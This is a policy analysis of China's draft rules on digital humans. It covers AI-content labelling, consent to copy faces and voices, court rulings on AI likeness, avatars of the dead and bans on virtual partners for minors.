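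A more practical problem is that people can remove labels. They can crop out a caption in the corner, or record a phone's screen, which creates a new file without the original metadata. The existing ban on removing labels helps only if the authorities can find the person who did it. Article 13 makes removal harder, because a sign close to the figure's face is more difficult to crop out than one at the edge of the picture. It would be stronger if providers had to put the sign into the video itself, because a sign that exists only as a layer in Tmall's app will not appear when someone copies the clip to another site.

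A permanent caption can spoil an artistic work. A virtual singer's fans don't need a reminder during every song, and a label over a film scene breaks the illusion that the audience came for. The Labelling Measures partly avoid this problem, since a video may need only two seconds of text, and the EU's AI Act requires less intrusive disclosure for evidently artistic works. As Huang describes it, Article 13 has no comparable flexibility. For fiction, a notice at the start and in the programme description would be enough, provided the exemption did not cover advertisements presented as drama.

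Honest speakers may also lose trust that they deserve. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or a human had written them, although the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A bank's avatar that correctly warns customers about a fraud might lose a similar amount of trust. A loss that small seems acceptable. If it is closer to the fall in sales that Luo and colleagues measured, honest companies will go back to human presenters and dishonest ones will have a strong reason to omit the label.

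*AI Policy Labeling* (2023), a policy paper from MIT, advised policymakers to decide which content to label, limit side effects on trust in media generally, and check that labels work in different settings. The draft rules apply the label to a very broad category. Their drafters could argue that a simple rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on how realistic a figure looks. As Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court told Xinhua, "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception."

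### Compliance since September 2025

Companies' compliance with the Labelling Measures is the best available evidence of whether they would obey Article 13. The CAC has found that both uploaders and large technology companies violated the measures. On 12 February 2026 it concluded investigations into several platforms that had spread AI content without the required labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. Hong Kong China News Agency also carried a report of action against 13,421 accounts over false information without AI labels.

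In April the CAC turned to the tools that make the content, summoning the operators of three products from ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, identified them as the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the generation site Jimeng (Dreamina) and Maoxiang (Catbox), an app for chatting with virtual characters. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reported breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI rules as well as the labelling rules. The CAC ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters. ByteDance has ample money and engineers, and the labelling rules had been in force for almost eight months, so the failures were probably not due to ignorance or lack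 of means.

The same month, the CAC began a wider campaign against the misuse of AI. Its totals are large:

| | First phase | Second phase, to 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |

These figures, from Hong Kong China News Agency, do not measure compliance with the labelling rules. The second phase focused on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and the CAC did not say how many of the items lacked a label. It also did not estimate how much synthetic content is online, so the totals could reflect widespread violations, vigorous enforcement or both. An independent audit of a random sample of videos would be a much better measure of compliance.

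Platforms have responded by improving detection. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), citing the CAC, reports that Douyin, Kuaishou, Taobao and others expanded their databases of faces, voices and known violations, and that chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen stepped up their labelling. These systems would help with computer-driven avatars, but much less with the actress in the motion-capture suit, whose stream has no "AIGC" field in its metadata and may contain no traces of AI generation. For figures like hers, platforms would have to rely mainly on the streamer's declaration or train new detectors to recognise computer graphics.

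## Consent to use a living person's face and voice

The draft rules address the copying of a living person's face and voice mainly in Article 7. According to the Huanqiu report, the article has three parts: separate consent before face or voice data is used, steps to take if the person withdraws consent, and respect for other people's rights.

### What Article 7 would require

According to Huang, any organisation or individual that models a figure, generates its image, builds its scenes or does something similar would have to obtain separate consent. A software firm that measures an actress's face to build a mesh is modelling. An agency that feeds her photographs into a program to get new pictures of her is generating an image. Scene building will involve sensitive data less often, but it would if a company recreated a patient's treatment from his medical records. In each case the duty arises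 while the company is building the figure, before the public sees it.

It is less clear whether an ordinary photograph would trigger the article. A holiday snapshot arguably becomes biometric data, and therefore sensitive, only when software extracts measurements from it. The legal scholar 王苑 (Wang Yuan, 2022) argued in *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断* that the statutory definition is vague and suggested looking at five factors: the person concerned, whoever processes the data, third parties, the nature of the information, and the purpose. The purpose would decide most avatar cases, because someone who loads an otherwise harmless family snapshot into avatar software intends to copy a face.

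Consent alone would not make the processing lawful. *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (王利明, Wang Liming, 2022) sums up the statutory rule as "specific purpose plus separate consent", and the law also requires the processing to be necessary. A shop that wants a virtual human to explain refunds has a use for an employee's face and voice but not for her medical history, even if she signs a consent form that covers it.

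Under the existing statute, the company must give the person a notice explaining who will process the data, why and how, what data it will take, how long it will keep the data and how the person can exercise their rights. For sensitive data, it must also explain why the processing is necessary and how it could affect the person. An actress should therefore learn that software will make her likeness say things she never said, as well as that a studio will scan her. Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) explains how a recommended national standard fills in operational details, but companies don't have to follow that standard.

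Influencers and actors often work through agencies, and an agency's signature may not count as the performer's own consent. Huang singles this out as a problem for brands, which may collect a performer's facial features, voice, movements and speech habits while dealing only with the agency. The safest course is a separate consent form that the performer reads and signs. Platforms have begun to ask for proof. Applicants to a Douyin-affiliated register of virtual characters are asked for the real person's ID number and photograph, according to 新腕儿's *抖音系确权虚拟形象！虚拟人也有"身份证"？* (2026).

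A parent or guardian would have to give the separate consent for children under 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. A 15-year-old could apparently consent to the use of her own data, but she would still usually need a parent's agreement to sign a modelling contract, because the Civil Code limits the contracts that minors can make alone.

### What happens when someone withdraws consent

The person could later withdraw consent. According to Digital Policy Alert, the company would then have to delete the personal information and could not keep it in any form. It would also have to deregister the digital human "unless otherwise agreed". Duan and colleagues mention the deregistration but not the exception, which could prove important because it appears to let the parties agree to keep the digital human registered after consent is withdrawn.

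The draft's duty to delete looks stricter than existing law. The Personal Information Protection Law already lets people withdraw consent and obliges companies to delete the data. But if deletion is technically difficult, a company may keep the data, provided it does nothing except store and protect it. A ban on keeping data "in any form" does not allow this. Companies could object that a departmental rule may not add to their duties without a basis in higher law, and the CAC might have to restore the statutory exception.

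The exception for other agreements seems to apply to the figure but not to the data. A recognisable digital copy of an actress is itself information about her, so if a contract lets a brand keep using the copy while the law requires the brand to delete her data, it is unclear what the brand could lawfully keep. The two rules are easier to reconcile if the parties agree to give the figure a new face and voice, so that the brand keeps the costume, scripts and software.

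Under the existing statute, withdrawing consent does not make a brand's earlier use of a person's face or voice unlawful. However, leaving an already published video online is arguably a new use each day. Huang advises companies to specify in the contract what happens to old material.

### Insults and borrowed names

A person who consents to a digital copy can still object to degrading uses of it. The draft would forbid infringing people's rights by defacing or smearing them, according to Duan and colleagues. The Civil Code already forbids doing this to a person's image, and also forbids forging the image by technical means. If a comedian licenses an avatar for a game and the studio releases a version that begs for money in rags, he could object even though he agreed to the scan. Satire is a harder case because caricature works by distorting someone, and neither text, as the lawyers describe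 them, sets out how far a cartoonist may go.

The draft would also protect well-known pen names, stage names and online names. If a shop gives an avatar the online name of a popular make-up streamer, her fans may assume she has endorsed the shop's lipstick, even if the avatar looks nothing like her. According to Han Kun's 2022 article on personality rights, the Civil Code protects such a name if it has a certain public reputation and its use by others could confuse people. Neither text is likely to protect the name of a streamer with very few followers.

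### Why an endorsement contract is not enough

A company that wants to create a digital double of a star must comply with three bodies of law, and permission under one does not count as permission under the others.

| | Data consent | Image and voice rights | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 7 if adopted | Civil Code | The parties' agreement |
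| When it matters | Someone processes the person's sensitive data | People can recognise the person | Someone does more or less than they agreed |
| How permission ends | The person withdraws it | The licence expires or a party ends it | The term expires or a party ends it |

An ordinary endorsement contract covers a photo shoot, a few filmed advertisements and perhaps a launch event. The star knows what she will say and can refuse a line she dislikes. A digital double removes that control because the brand can produce a new performance every hour. The Civil Code supports Huang's view that an endorsement deal does not cover a double, because it requires courts to resolve doubts about an image licence in favour of the person pictured.

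Huang would have the contract specify the rights covered, the territory, the channels, the term, the products and the commercial settings. Huang would also have it state whether the brand may retrain the model or generate new content, and what happens to the model's parameters when the contract ends. Some performers already sign licences like this. Legal Daily's *为数字角色"建档"破解商业化监管溯源难题* (2026) describes "digital double" agreements that limit AI performances, and contrasts them with the other lawful route, creating a character that isn't based on a real person.

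### How the courts have ruled

The first leading case, decided by the Beijing Internet Court, involved a bookkeeping app. Users could create an "AI companion", choose its name, picture and relationship to them, and train it with images and phrases. Many chose a famous television presenter, whom the published case calls He. The company then opened the character to other users. The presenter sued over his name, his image and his general personality rights, which protect freedom and dignity.

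The company argued that users had uploaded the pictures. The court rejected this defence because the company's design and algorithms had encouraged and organised the uploads, so it was no longer a neutral technical service. The court also found that the character combined He's name, face and personality into a virtual image of him, and that inventing relationships with it affected his dignity. It ordered an apology and about 200,000 yuan in compensation. The Supreme People's Court put the case on its April 2022 list of model personality rights cases, and Han Kun reads it as confirming that a person's rights extend to their virtual image.

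In April 2024 the same court decided what Xinhua calls the country's first case on an AI-generated voice. A voice actress had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave them to a software company, which used one to build a text-to-speech product. Another firm bought access to the product for its app, and the actress discovered her voice in videos she had never recorded.

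The court held that her rights covered the synthetic voice because listeners could recognise her from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. The media company's copyright in the recordings of her did not include the right to let others turn her voice into software. The media and software companies had to pay her 250,000 yuan, while the firm that had bought the product in good faith owed no damages. The sum exceeds the highest fine in the draft, so a lawsuit could cost a company more than a penalty from the CAC.

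In June 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a face-swapping app that had taken videos of a woman who models traditional dress, replaced her face and sold the results as templates for customers' own faces. The court rejected her image rights claim because nobody could recognise her from the costume, make-up and movements that remained, but upheld her personal information claim because the app had to process her face in order to remove it. She therefore had a remedy even though she no longer appeared in the product, and Article 7 would extend the same logic to digital humans.

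Brands can be held liable along with the promoters they hire. In a case that the court publicised in September 2025, promotional videos for books sold by a shop used a clone of a parenting expert's voice. The court held both the shop and the promoter liable because the shop had not properly checked the videos.

### The September 2026 guidelines

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes. In its launch statement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court describes them as applying existing statutes. Judges can therefore use them now, whether or not the draft rules are adopted.

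CCTV's *最高法发文明确"AI换脸拟声"等案件裁判规则* (2026) sets out the rules on copying people:

- Anyone who uses AI to process a person's name or image without consent, generates a recognisable digital figure and uses or publishes it infringes that person's rights.
- Anyone who trains on a person's voice without consent and generates a recognisable imitation of its timbre, intonation and style infringes the person's rights in the voice.
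- Anyone who makes such a figure or voice misbehave or tell lies, and so lowers the person's standing, infringes their reputation.

A separate rule covers copies of the dead.

Liability normally depends on fault. The law professor Shen Weixing, in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), defends this as keeping legal risk from discouraging innovation. Fault is harder to show when a general-purpose generator produces a stranger's face than when a seller clones a film star. The guidelines adapt the Civil Code's notice rule for such generators. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article from the court's newspaper, a provider becomes liable if it does not promptly stop generating the infringing content after the victim notifies it. Xinhua reports that a user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content can also be liable.

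Victims can also ask for an injunction before the case ends. Xinhua gives the example of someone whose altered face is used in false sexual claims, where waiting could do lasting harm. Shen adds that an injunction must not go further than necessary. For example, a court might order a platform to take down one avatar, but not to close its avatar tool.

If a seller's use of AI to impersonate a celebrity amounts to fraud, shoppers can claim punitive damages. Under consumer law, these are normally three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Someone who bought a 60-yuan jar of cream could claim 500 yuan on top of a refund. The celebrity would have to sue separately.

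The guidelines are less strict for companies that train models. Reasonable use of personal information that is already lawfully public is generally not an infringement unless the person has expressly refused, but uses with a major effect on someone still need consent. Under this rule, a laboratory could probably train a general image model on published photographs of an actor. The rule is much less likely to cover a shop that uses the same photographs to build a recognisable digital double of him to sell shampoo, since that would surely have a major effect on him.

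That exception makes a protest from six months earlier more significant. In March 2026, more than 20 voice actors from a well-known Chinese dubbing company jointly opposed AI "voice theft", and other prominent actors followed. According to Legal Daily, they forbade anyone to collect their voices for AI training or synthesis without permission, or to generate audio or video that sounded highly similar to them. A public statement cannot create new rights, but it is strong evidence that the actors have expressly refused, so a company that trained on their published recordings would struggle to rely on the exception. Their ban on similar voices is weaker, because nobody owns a type of voice and the guidelines protect a voice only if it is recognisable.

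### Testing the rules on hard cases

If someone sculpts a digital salesman by hand that looks exactly like a famous actor, Article 7 would probably not apply, because they processed no sensitive data. The actor's image right would still apply, as it does to an animator's drawing. According to Tang, the draft would also bar figures that have a specific person's identifiable traits and are made without consent. Mondaq's commentator expects consent rules to matter for lookalike spokespeople. People can be recognizable from context as well as from their faces. Han Kun cites a case in which a silhouette was enough because the surrounding article made clear which artist it showed.

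The answer is less obvious if a randomly generated face happens to match a schoolteacher in Chengdu. The lawyer Wang Jun told Legal Daily that "AI random generation" is not an automatic excuse if the public would connect the character with a particular person. But the public has never heard of the teacher, and the company could not have known about her. She should be able to have the face changed once her pupils start associating her with the character, but damages for the period before she complained would be hard to justify under a fault rule.

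**A face blended from several actors.** Legal Daily found viewers of AI dramas complaining that the male lead seemed to have a particular star's face blended in. The star has a good claim over his image if viewers can name him, but the image claims probably fail if the producer has mixed five actors so thoroughly that nobody can recognise any of them. Article 7 would still require consent from all five if the producer used their biometric data, and the face-swapping judgment supports the same conclusion. The actors would struggle to prove that use, since someone who can't see himself in the result has no reason to suspect anything. The rule would therefore depend on producers keeping records of their source material and regulators asking to see them.

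Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to every face in a general image model's training data. It makes more sense to distinguish a producer who picks five actors for their looks from a laboratory that trains on millions of public pictures. The guidelines allow that distinction, but the draft's reported wording does not clearly make it.

A company might clone a voice actor's voice with his consent, and listeners might mistake it for a more famous actor's because the two sound alike by chance. The guidelines' voice rule describes someone who trains on a person's voice and imitates it, and the company did not train on the famous actor's voice. He could still argue that the Civil Code protects voices like images, so it should be enough that listeners recognise him. This would be unfair to the first actor, who would lose the right to license his own voice because he sounds like somebody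 better known. Voices are also easier to confuse than faces. The company should win if it can produce the first actor's recordings and licence, unless it exploited the resemblance, for instance by giving the avatar the famous actor's catchphrase.

Suppose a shop models its refund avatar on an employee, who then leaves for a competitor whose customers recognise her from the shop's app. If her employment contract doesn't mention avatars, it gives the shop little basis for using her likeness, because employing someone does not require copying her. If she signed a separate consent form, she could withdraw her consent under Article 7, and the shop would have to delete her data. If she licensed her image without a fixed term, the Civil Code lets either side end the licence after reasonable notice. She also may not have consented freely, since few junior employees will refuse a manager's request.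 Losing the avatar would do the shop little harm, because it can give the same script to a stock avatar.

The case is harder for the performer behind a virtual singer. Her company owns the character, her face never appears, and fans know only her voice. The 2024 judgment suggests that the company needs her permission to replace her with a clone of her voice after she leaves, even if it owns every song she recorded.

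If a star withdraws her consent after a company has trained a model on her scans and recordings, the company can easily delete those files. Removing her influence from the model is harder because training spreads it across millions of numerical parameters. If the company trained a small model on her alone, it can delete the whole model. If her recordings were a tiny part of the data for a general speech model, removing her influence completely may require retraining the model without them, which is expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to verify that nothing is left.

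A ban on keeping data "in any form" could be read to cover those parameters. A workable test would be whether the model can still produce a recognisable copy of her. If it can, the company has in effect kept her voice, even if a filter blocks her name from prompts. If no prompt can produce such a copy, requiring a complete retraining would be expensive and do very little to protect her. The CAC could write this test into the final text. Until then, Huang's advice to agree by contract what happens to the parameters is sensible, though a contract cannot remove a statutory duty to delete.

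### Revocable consent and the investor's risk

A drinks company that pays a star three million yuan for an avatar wants to be sure it can use the avatar for the full three-year term. It may spend another three million on software, scripts and advertising space. If the star can withdraw consent at any time, she can threaten to do so in the second month unless the company pays her more. Huang says the tension between stable licences and withdrawal of consent deserves the most attention in practice.

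The case for letting a performer withdraw consent is that she can't know what she is agreeing to. Licensing an avatar commits her to thousands of performances that nobody has written yet, rather than the single one she would give in a filmed advertisement, and the technology will change during the contract. Her circumstances may also change, for example if she becomes a doctor or learns that the drink she advertises is unsafe. The argument is stronger for unknown actors, who may sell a scan for a day's wages and find their faces used to advertise loans for years.

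The Civil Code suggests a compromise. A person who has licensed their image for a fixed term can end the licence early for a legitimate reason, with reasonable notice, but must compensate the other side for its losses unless the reason was beyond their responsibility. The star could therefore stop the avatar, but she would have to pay for the damage if she did so merely to get a better offer. This deals with most of the hold-up problem without forcing her to let the avatar continue. Courts would need to watch for penalties so large that nobody could afford to withdraw.

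The words "unless otherwise agreed" could upset this balance. If they let any contract rule out deregistration, software firms will put that clause in their standard terms, and people with the least bargaining power will be the first to lose the right. If the exception is very narrow, investors will pay less for digital doubles or choose invented characters instead. The CAC could limit the exception to a short winding-down period and to finished works such as films, where removing one actor would destroy everyone else's work. New performances would have to stop, since the star could not have approved them in advance.

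## Digital humans of the dead

Article 7 doesn't fit dead performers, who can't refuse a digital copy, set conditions for it or change their minds. It requires the separate consent of a natural person, and a person's legal capacity ends at death. The draft would therefore treat the dead separately. According to Duan and colleagues, it sets norms for using the "personality interests" of the dead, one of the points on which it goes beyond the Human-like Interaction Measures. The term refers to what Chinese law still protects of a person's name, image, reputation and privacy after death, when the person can no longer hold rights.

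The lawyers do not quote these norms or explain whose permission a company would need, whether one relative could consent for all, whether a refusal the person made while alive would count, or when the protection would end. Huang's guide does not mention the dead. For now, families have to rely on existing law, which settles only some of these points.

### What relatives can do under existing law

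Article 994 of the Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue anyone who harms that person's name, image, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Siblings, grandparents and grandchildren can sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead.

The Beijing Internet Court recently applied this rule to an online shop. Beijing News (2026) reported in *电商擅用已逝百岁老人肖像推销，五子女获商业使用侵权赔偿* that a biotechnology company had advertised its goods with a photograph of Yao, a man who had died aged over 100. His five surviving children sued. The court found no evidence that anyone had authorised the advertisement, and ordered the company to apologise on the shop's homepage and pay for the children's distress, losses and costs. The case involved an ordinary photograph, but the same reasoning would cover an avatar of Yao selling the same goods.

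The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidelines directly address avatars. Under them, close relatives can sue under Article 994 if someone makes or uses a digital figure of a dead person without authorisation and this harms the person's name, image or reputation. The rule for living people does not require separate proof of harm. The harm requirement for the dead might protect a respectful tribute that nobody authorised, although the Yao case suggests that courts will treat commercial use as harm in itself. The guidelines don't specify who can give authorisation.

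That gap matters most for dead celebrities. According to Han Kun's 2022 article, a licence a star granted in life remains valid until it expires, and the fees owed under it belong to the estate. If the star never granted one, it is disputed whether the heirs can. Article 994 gives them a claim against people who harm the deceased, which is different from a right to sell the star's image. Broadcasters have acted on the view that heirs can license it. At Jiangsu TV's 2022 New Year concert, a digital Teresa Teng, the Taiwanese singer who died in 1995, sang three songs with the living singer Zhou Shen. A foundation chaired by her brother coordinated the performance.

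The Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. A daughter could use this right to ask a messaging service for her late father's voice messages. But the law does not expressly let her consent on his behalf to new uses, such as training a model on his voice. His chat history also contains messages from living friends, who keep all their rights.

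### The trade in avatars

Cheng (2025), in *The law of digital afterlife*, describes China as the country where the technology for digital humans of the dead and its commercial use are most advanced. Customers supply recordings, pictures and other personal data. Zhang (2025), in *AI 'resurrection'?*, explains that in return they get an avatar that converses as though the dead person were still alive.

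Super Brain is one of the best-known companies making avatars for grieving families. In late 2023 it charged roughly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a basic one. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) describes a 47-year-old customer in Liaoning province who approached the company after her father died of cancer and now talks online with an avatar that looks and sounds like him. The draft rules would probably apply to Super Brain because it sells to the public, even though only one family uses each avatar.

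Mourners can also make a simpler version themselves. *AI"复活"逝者要有清晰边界* (2026), a commentary on Sina, describes how Xue Hanlin, an AI graduate student at Peking University, took a little over three hours to make an AI agent of his father, who had died five years earlier. The draft would not cover a project like his because he was not offering a service to the public, and the data statute also exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes. Strict rules for companies could therefore push some mourners towards home-made avatars with no safeguards.

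Strangers have also made avatars of the dead, mostly of celebrities. In March 2024, social media accounts posted AI videos in which dead entertainers, including the singer Coco Lee and the actor Qiao Renliang, greeted their fans. Qiao's father objected that nobody had asked the family, said the video reopened old wounds and demanded its removal. The makers presented such videos as tributes, but some also advertised paid services for recreating other people's relatives. A few weeks later, legal experts told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2024) that anyone who recreates a dead person without permission from either the person or the family risks civil liability, and in serious cases prosecution. The 2026 guidelines make a claim like Qiao's father's much easier to bring, because they refer specifically to unauthorised avatars.

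### Comfort and prolonged grief

The customer in Liaoning told AFP that talking to her father's avatar left her "fully recharged in an instant". Her friends feared she would never move on and called the comfort false. She answered that the comfort might be simulated but the love behind it was real. Her account deserves some weight because she, unlike her friends, had used the avatar. But people who regret buying one are probably less willing to talk to a reporter.

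Some scholars think the wish to stay close to the dead is a good enough reason to allow avatars. In *"数字逝者"技术的媒介性与关系型规制*, the legal scholar Chen Xiyi (陈曦宜, 2025) bases the avatars' legitimacy on "maintaining bonds", an interest that belongs to the relationship rather than to the dead person or the mourner alone. Families already maintain such bonds through photographs and visits to graves, but an avatar also produces new speech. A father's avatar could tell his son that he is forgiven, even if the father never forgave him.

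The philosopher Wang Zhenhui (王振辉) discusses this difference in *从尸祭到数字祭*, a Confucian account of avatars. In ancient Chinese sacrifices, a living person called a personator sat in the place of the dead. Tablets later replaced the personator, and portraits replaced the tablets. Wang thinks an avatar could be the next step if families use it within mourning rites, where everyone understands that it represents the dead person. He warns that outside these rites, mourners may come to depend on the avatar or treat it as a substitute for the person, which upsets the Confucian balance between expressing grief fully and restraining it. Regulators could not enforce a rite, but a company could make an avatar available only on certain days, such as the spring tomb-sweeping festival.

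The main medical worry is prolonged grief disorder, in which intense longing for the dead persists for at least six months and disrupts a person's life. Wenhui Bao cited research suggesting that avatars may interfere with how the brain processes grief and keep people from moving past their loss. An avatar that always answers could plausibly have this effect, since mourning partly involves learning that the dead person will not answer any more.

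There is much less evidence from users than either side's confidence suggests. In *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who were actively using chatbots. They said the bots helped them cope in several ways, including as a listener, a friend and a simulation of the person who had died. Ten volunteers who had chosen to use chatbots cannot represent mourners in general, and without a comparison group the researchers could not tell whether the bots shortened or prolonged anyone's grief. A chatbot also does not have the same effect as a moving face with a familiar voice. Settling the matter would take a study that follows a few hundred bereaved people, with and without avatars, for at least a year. Until then, it would be hard to justify either banning avatars for adults or advertising them as therapy.

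### When the customer is in mourning

Hong and Ruan (洪长晖 and 阮诗文, 2025), in *人工智能"复活"技术*, argue that the commercial drive behind services that recreate the dead turns people into data and neglects the rights of the dead. It can also harm the living, because a company that charges by the month earns most from customers who can't let go. The Human-like Interaction Measures already forbid services from inducing emotional dependence, and Huang warns companies not to obstruct users who want to leave or press them too hard to stay. A service would clearly violate the Measures if its avatar of a dead husband begged his widow not to cancel her subscription.

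The opposite problem arises when the company closes. The DoNews column *用AI"复活"家人，似乎不是个好生意* (2026) describes the closure of HereAfter, an American company that recorded people's memories while they were alive and later played them back to answer relatives' questions. It charged from $3.99 a month or a one-time fee of $199.99. In July 2026 its users learned that it was closing and that they had to email the company to get their recordings back. Users would still be able to hear the recordings, but could no longer ask questions and have them played in reply. StoryFile, which made interactive videos, had filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024 after raising $9.5 million.

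These failures should concern the CAC, because a family that has paid for an avatar of a dead parent may feel its loss as a second bereavement. The final measures could require companies to give several months' notice before closing and to return the original recordings in a common file format. Keeping the avatar running would be harder, since it may depend on a model that the company only rents.

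### Who decides

**Relatives who disagree.** Suppose a widow orders an avatar of her husband and their son finds it unbearable. Article 994 ranks them equally and has no provision making her permission binding on him. Data law doesn't rank them, so she could request a copy of the husband's messages while the son asked the same company to delete them. Chen Xiyi proposes replacing a system based on consent given in life with negotiation among the people affected, and distinguishes private mourning, collective mourning in a shared space, and mourning that one person's actions have made public. One workable rule based on these distinctions would let the widow use the avatar at home without her son's agreement, as she could keep a photograph he disliked, but require his agreement before she put it on a public memorial page. Commercial use should require the agreement of everyone in the first rank.

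Super Brain's most famous avatar shows why it matters which relatives a company asks for consent. After a man died in a car accident, his family hired the company to hide his death from his elderly mother. The avatar copied his speech and movements so closely that she took it for her son on a video call. A clip of her talking to it spread in April 2026, and a related hashtag drew more than 90 million views. The founder called the deception a "well-intentioned lie" and told AFP that the company always obtains the family's consent. But nobody could have asked for the mother's consent without revealing the death, even though she ranks equally with a widow or a child under Article 994.

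Such a call would break the draft's labelling rule, and the rule seems right here, even if the family meant well. The lie took away her chance to mourn her son, and she might have found out later in a crueller way. There may be a stronger case for deceiving someone with advanced dementia, who would otherwise learn of the death again every day, but a doctor would judge that better than an avatar company.

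**A person who refused in life.** A woman tells her children that she never wants a digital copy of herself, and after her death they order one. Her wishes can block their right under data law to obtain her information from companies, but they still have their own photographs of her and the messages she sent them. If they all agree, nobody is left with a claim under Article 994. The supreme court's guidelines forbid using the names and images of the dead against "public order and good morals", but a court can apply this only if somebody brings a case. The CAC could protect her better by prohibiting companies from making an avatar if they know of a written refusal, and by requiring them to ask customers whether one exists. Some children would lie about the refusal, but many would probably not want to.

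**A grandchild under 18.** The draft bans virtual relatives for minors, as the Human-like Interaction Measures already do. Read literally, the ban covers a copy of a 12-year-old girl's dead grandmother as well as an invented grandmother. Her parents could not consent to the copy on her behalf, because as Duan and colleagues describe the Measures, a guardian's consent allows children under 14 to use other kinds of human-like service, but not this one. The ban makes sense for an avatar that chats with her every night, since she may find it harder than an adult to remember that it is an avatar. It makes much less sense for a short birthday message that the family watches together. The CAC could exempt fixed messages like this, because a child can't form a relationship with them.

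If a tourism company had a digital Li Bai, the eighth-century poet, recite advertisements for rice wine, none of his descendants could sue, because the Civil Code's list of close relatives ends with grandchildren. Even Confucius's well-documented descendants could not sue over an avatar of him. In effect, protection under Article 994 ends when the last grandchild dies. China makes an exception for heroes and martyrs, whose names, images and reputations prosecutors can defend in court if there are no close relatives or the relatives do not sue.

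## Virtual partners and relatives for minors

The draft's ban on virtual relatives is one of several that would protect everyone under 18. According to the Huanqiu report, nobody could offer minors a digital human service that

- provides a virtual intimate relationship, such as a virtual relative or partner,
- induces them to overspend or to adopt a religion, or
- contains material that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, offend against public morals, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits.

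The draft would also forbid inducing minors to become addicted to digital humans.

The ban on intimate relationships depends only on the role the figure plays. A provider would break it by offering a 15-year-old a virtual boyfriend, even if he was free, polite and encouraged her to study. The other bans depend on what the figure does or might cause. A digital stuntman who shows children how to jump between roofs would be illegal even if no child tried it, because the material only has to be capable of prompting imitation. The term "extreme emotions" is vaguer, since a good sad story can also make a child very upset.

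A virtual singer who tells a 13-year-old fan that she will be heartbroken unless he buys another gift would be inducing him to overspend. A digital monk could presumably explain his temple's history to a school class but not urge the pupils to become Buddhists. Since 2022, China's rules on online religious information have forbidden inducing minors to adopt a religion, so this part of the draft adds little.

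### The ban already in force

Article 14 of the Human-like Interaction Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, already imposes the same ban on most AI companion apps. The CAC's December 2025 draft of the Measures would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. In the final text, guardian consent applies only to children under 14 using other human-like services.

Providers must also offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must let parents receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Published accounts of the digital human draft mention no such mode.

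| | Digital human draft | Human-like Interaction Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | Banned for minors | Banned for minors |
| Content that may prompt unsafe imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits | Banned for minors | Banned for minors |
| Spending | No inducing minors to overspend | No manipulating any user into unreasonable decisions |
| Religion | No inducing minors to adopt one | No content that carries on illegal religious activities |
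| Addiction | No inducing minors; anti-addiction prompts | No inducing any user; a reminder after every two hours of continuous use |

The Measures cover only AI, so the draft would extend the ban to a virtual boyfriend played by an actor through motion capture. This would close a gap, but probably a small one, because an actor can talk to far fewer teenagers than a language model can.

Duan and colleagues argue that users often project more emotion onto a companion that has only text or a voice, because a visible figure leaves less to the imagination. A face therefore doesn't necessarily make a companion more dangerous, which is a good reason for both sets of rules to contain the same ban rather than a stricter one for figures with faces.

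### What makes a relationship "intimate"?

Both texts give relatives and partners as examples of intimate relationships and leave the list open. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticise the Measures for unclear concepts and recommend pairing a general definition with a list of examples.

Every service the Measures cover offers sustained emotional interaction, yet guardians can consent to some of these services. This suggests that emotional warmth alone doesn't make a relationship intimate, since guardians would otherwise have nothing left to consent to. A more sensible test is whether the service presents the figure as the child's own relative or partner and has it act that way.

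A virtual tutor should not count as a virtual relative just because she is called "big sister", which Chinese children politely call almost any older girl. She is a teacher if she explains fractions and praises correct answers, but she becomes a virtual relative if she tells a lonely boy that she is his real sister and missed him while he was at school. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the Measures exempt educational services without ongoing emotional interaction. The draft has no known exemption of this kind, so a tutor with a human face would have to rely on "intimate" being read to exclude ordinary teaching.

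A 16-year-old might play a game in which her character falls in love with a prince. Every player hears the same lines, and the story ends. This is closer to a romantic novel than to a relationship, and it would be odd to ban the game while letting her read the novel. The case is different if the prince sends her messages after the story is over, remembers her exams and says he can't sleep without her, because he is then courting the player rather than her character. The draft's wording could cover both versions, so game companies would need the CAC to distinguish them explicitly.

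The draft would ban a paid private chat in which a virtual idol calls a 14-year-old fan her boyfriend, even if a performer wrote and spoke her lines. Telling 50,000 fans that she loves them is different, because it doesn't make her anyone's girlfriend. Similarly, Chinese livestream hosts routinely greet their viewers as "family" without becoming their relatives.

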